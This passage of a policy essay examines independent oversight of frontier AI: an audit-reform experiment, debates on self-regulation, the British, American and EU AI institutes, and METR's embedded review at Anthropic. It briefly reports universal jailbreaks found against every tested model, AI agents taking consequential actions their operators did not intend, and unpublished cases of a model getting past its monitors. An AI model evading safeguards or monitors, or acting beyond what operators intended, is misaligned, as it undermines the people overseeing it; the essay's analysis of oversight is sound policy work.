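In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, while owners of the other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Independent engineers soon returned to some plants to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

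Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

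Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. This is a reason not to rely on registration alone. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but what a qualified auditor reports may still depend on who chose her and whether anyone will check her work.

The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks or the central fund. An AI scheme should therefore copy the whole package if it can. Each developer would pay into a common fund at a rate it did not set. An independent body would choose the evaluator for each model, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Tests are easier to repeat on AI than on smoke because the second team can use an identical copy of the model.

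Other parts would be harder to copy. Gujarat had many plants and auditors, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Some of these have close personal ties to developers, as METR does to OpenAI. With only three or four evaluators available, a company could have a good idea of which one would evaluate it and might try to stay on good terms with all of them.

Gujarat's auditors also measured emissions against a limit set by the government, whereas an auditor under SB 53 would check a developer against its own framework. If that framework set its danger threshold too high, the company could pass an honest, independent audit and still release a dangerous model. Audit reform would improve the reports but would not correct the threshold.

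### The dispute over self-regulation

Gadinis is more optimistic about company rules than most critics. He thinks that firms often invent good governance before lawmakers do, and that the EU copied much of their work in its AI Act. Microsoft's internal reviewers have handled more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. Outsiders invited to test models have also found problems. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and found a way around its safeguards.

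These examples show that some companies have worked hard on safety, sometimes to their own disadvantage. They are weaker evidence of what a company will do when a safeguard threatens an important launch. Gadinis accepts that structures alone are not enough, since OpenAI's non-profit board tried to restrain the company's chief executive and failed, so he also wants independent standards and audits.

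In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI proposes letting developers inform federal rules but not write them. ARI says that over the past year companies have weakened their safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they set for themselves. A law like SB 53 makes it visible when a company weakens its commitments but still permits it. ARI wants the government to have the final say over standards and to make them mandatory.

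Other critics reject self-regulation. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told a trade publication that it "is not viable", and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. But liability applies after harm has occurred, and American regulation of frontier models has so far mostly enforced what companies wrote. For the next year or two, the practical alternative to a flawed industry body may be to have no common standard.

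Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's safety chapter, takes this more practical view. He told Kahn that he understood why Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits. Hassabis would make testing compulsory once it had proved effective, and the White House accord provides for legislation to be considered over time. Neither plan sets a date or specifies who would decide when to make the change. The United States moved from voluntary to compulsory safety management in offshore drilling only after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

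## Government AI institutes: can the state know enough without the companies?

Compulsory testing only helps if someone outside the companies can run the tests and understand the results. Britain and the United States have government AI safety institutes, whose scientists test advanced models and study their risks. The European Union has given the job to its AI Office. In the worked example, a regulator with good tests of its own did better than one that relied on the company's advice or let the company decide. But the example assumed that the regulator had something to test.

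A government can know much less than a developer and still be better off deciding for itself. Suppose its tests narrow the right rule to a range of width w, for an average loss of w²/12. If the company wants a rule 0.1 too lax, using the tests beats relying on the company's unverified advice when w is below about 0.61, and beats letting the company decide when w is below about 0.35. If the company wants a rule 0.3 too lax, tests that narrow the range at all beat both.

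### People, computers and access

Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% the year before, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2025. American institutions produced 40 of these models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. Britain is unlikely to catch up soon. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

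A government can hire skilled people and buy computing power, as frontier developers do, but it can see the developers' models and records only if they consent or a law requires them to give access.

Government institutes can hire AI experts, but it is difficult. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 it advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic was offering more than $300,000 for research posts in San Francisco. The real gap was probably wider, because company staff often receive shares too. People who accept the lower pay presumably care about the work, but the institute cannot count on keeping them while developers are recruiting.

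Whether a state has enough computing power depends mostly on money. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, according to the annual report of DSIT, Britain's science department. The government has since announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Testing a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a public institute does not need data centres as large as a developer's.

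But more computers would not give Britain access to the models. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* describes a July 2026 report in which a House of Commons committee warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology. The committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's. Even a developer that wants to cooperate with a foreign institute may need its own government's permission.

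Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download their weights. A government can test them without the developer's help, much as a laboratory can buy cigarettes and test them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American institute assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But the test comes after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

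A downloaded model also comes without the developer's records of failed tests, near misses and staff use of unreleased versions. Boeing recorded its test pilot's slow reaction in internal documents, and nobody could have learned of it by inspecting a finished aircraft.

### What the British institute has found

DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. This lets it compare unreleased models from different companies, which a developer can't do because its rivals don't share theirs.

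One of its findings concerns how long a cyber task a model can reliably complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above the trend. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year. A single company's release notes would not reveal an industry-wide trend.

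The institute also tests companies' safeguards. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. Despite this large improvement, the experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

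These results help an official decide how far to trust a company's safeguards. They are less useful for judging whether a release is acceptable, because someone still has to decide how many hours of expert effort are enough.

Government testers can have accidents too. Narayan's statement covered several cases of AI agents taking consequential actions their operators had not intended, and the AI Security Institute had itself reported one of them. Any rule on containing models during tests should therefore apply to government testers as well as developers.

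The institute has financial and research ties to the companies it tests. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside alignment researchers. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later.

This money funds outside research that might otherwise not happen, not tests of the backers' models. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies fund shared tools but not standards, and this research is closer to the tools. Still, an institute that hopes for another contribution has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the contributor. An easy precaution would be to separate the staff who raise the money from those who write up the tests.

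The government could easily replace the companies' share. Its 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute will get only part of that.

### A committee asks for legal powers

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed official criticism so far of Britain's reliance on voluntary access. It praises the institute's work but points out that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model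 is safe.

That last problem would remain even if every company cooperated fully with testing. The institute could find that a model was dangerous and tell the developer, and the developer could still release it.

The committee lists ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include no legal power to get access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee also wants mandatory incident reports, safety evidence before release and better protection for whistleblowers, and it suggests that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. It says the government has to keep, fund and constantly refresh its expertise at the frontier, because it cannot manage AI safety without the right people.

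The committee also says that decisions about how much risk is acceptable "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament and informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. Under the EU's code and California's SB 53, by contrast, each company sets its own danger thresholds. The committee's proposal would firewall companies from these decisions but leave them free to supply information.

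The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had reached a similar view in July. It wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when harm occurs, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Separating the scientists from the enforcers could let the government's AI institute keep a working relationship with developers, though developers might become more guarded once they knew its findings were going to the regulator.

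The government has not committed to a law. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, proposing four international guardrails, including one that would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. He plans to seek agreement on them when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he suggested that these experts could work inside the companies. Byrne welcomed the principles as close to his committee's own, then asked whether the companies would accept them. Burnham answered that some people in the industry, worried by the pace of development,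 had told him intervention was needed.

For now, the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. It did not announce a power to demand a model, so companies can decline the offer, though those that say they want intervention may well accept it.

A British access law would also have to reach developers based abroad. The committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the EU does in its own market. But some developers might then release their models in Britain late or not at all, and a threat to do so would be more credible than in the EU because the British market is smaller.

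### The American institute and the AI Office

The American institute, CAISI, has a mandate that goes beyond testing, and parts of it can conflict. NIST describes the renamed centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It sets up voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and helps the industry develop voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

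An official in that position might have to publish a finding that another government could use to justify restricting an American model. The offshore oil regulator had a related conflict because it was responsible for both drilling safety and drilling revenue. There is no evidence that CAISI has held back a result for this reason, but a body that only ran tests would not face this conflict.

Its mandate directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples do not include loss of control over AI, which is one of the four risks that companies must assess under the EU's code.

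In 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CIO Dive reported that the new agreements built on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic and let the government test models before and after release. CAISI therefore has agreements with most leading American developers, but Meta is not among the companies named.

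Money is tighter. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts the centre's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. American nuclear utilities spent roughly that much on INPO in 2011 to inspect a technology that changed much more slowly.

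Despite its small budget, the centre is examining whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It has drafted guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. Government staff write the guidance and developers can comment on it, so companies can correct technical mistakes without writing the test. But the guidance will not require anyone to run the test.

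The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its units worked on safety. The others worked on areas such as research funding and innovation. Unlike the British and American institutes, the Office has legal powers.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Over 100 technical staff | About $10 million in fiscal 2026 | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work |
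| Basis for access | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| If a developer refuses | Cannot compel access | Cannot compel access | Can impose fines or restrict sales |

After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, the AI Office could send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, while the British and American institutes could only have asked again. But the AI Act's research exemption may cover models still in development, and the British and American institutes often do their testing at that stage. The AI Office may therefore have a weaker right to see models in development, which it most needs to check, than models already on sale.

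### What METR saw at Anthropic

The evaluator METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in October and November 2026. They show most clearly so far what an outsider can learn with a company's permission and how much the outsider can then tell the public.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models as of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all the review's conclusions.

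METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because it trusted the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission need not imply bad faith, since a company may have good reasons to withhold examples of how a model got past its monitors. But it shows why a regulator should not rely on what a company chooses to publish.

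The agreement is also less reassuring than it sounds because weak capabilities keep models safe only temporarily. If the models improve faster than the safeguards, the same reviewers could reach the opposite conclusion from a similar report a year later.

METR then gained much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

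Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

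A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator needs to know about this kind of disagreement, and a company that judges itself against its own framework has little reason to announce it.

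So METR published its whole review when it had seen only one document, but could not publish much of its evidence when it had seen far more. How much it can publish also depends on the subject. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. How a company uses AI to build better AI is probably among its most valuable secrets, and its competitors also read METR's reports.

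Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sound, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it contains. Even if they could see the evidence, they would have trouble judging it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both METR and Anthropic very uncertain.

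A public body with legal access could reduce this problem without publishing secrets. Bank supervisors read confidential files and can order a bank to hold more capital without making those files public. An AI regulator could similarly read the redacted evidence and act on it, whereas METR can only try to persuade others to act.

### Would a tester that depends on goodwill go easy on companies?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accounting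 rules would probably disqualify an auditor with ties that close.

Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot tell a supervisor to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and so does a government institute whose agreements with companies are voluntary.

The published work of METR and the British institute does not look especially gentle. METR criticised Anthropic's report while the company could still veto the review. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times'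 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is reasonable evidence that voluntary access does not silence testers. It is weaker evidence against the more likely problem, which is that a tester criticises the industry in general but words its findings about a particular company more carefully. The passages Burnham read out from the letter don't name a developer. If an institute left an awkward result out of a report, the public would not be able to tell.

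A legal right of access would free institutes from the fear that developers will stop inviting them to test, but it would not make them tougher. The FAA had full legal authority over Boeing and still gave way to it. Publication rules would also help. If an institute committed in advance to publishing its main conclusion on every model it tests, a missing report would be easy to notice. It could also commit to stating whether the developer had asked for changes, as METR did in October.

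### Can public testers keep up?

Models may also improve faster than governments can learn to test them. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows fivefold in a year, tests that are hard today will soon be too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. The longer tests needed to replace them take more time to write and run.

They also cost more. A model often performs better when a tester lets it use more computing power, so a cheap test can make it look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attacker with more money than the tester could get better performance from the same model. On a $10 million budget, CAISI would have to choose which models to test thoroughly.

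Suppose the institute in the worked example falls behind, so that its tests narrow the right rule to a third of the range this year but only to two-thirds next year. If the company wants a rule 0.1 too lax, the average loss rises from 0.009 to 0.037, slightly worse than listening to the company. If the company wants a rule 0.3 too lax, the outdated tests are still better than its advice. An institute that cannot keep up with every developer should therefore focus most on those with the strongest reasons to mislead it.

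More money would solve part of the problem. Governments could charge developers for the tests, as New York will charge them to fund its new office, so that the budget grows with the industry. The British institute has gotten past companies' safeguards, which suggests that a well-funded public body can recruit people who can find what companies missed.

Public staff could also watch a developer run its most expensive tests instead of repeating them all. This would save money and keep their knowledge current, and it is roughly what Burnham suggested when he proposed placing experts inside the companies. But it would put them in daily contact with people whose work they judge and who might later offer them jobs. The government could move them between developers every year or so and have colleagues outside the companies repeat a sample of the tests. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, a developer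 that disliked the staff's findings could ask them to leave.
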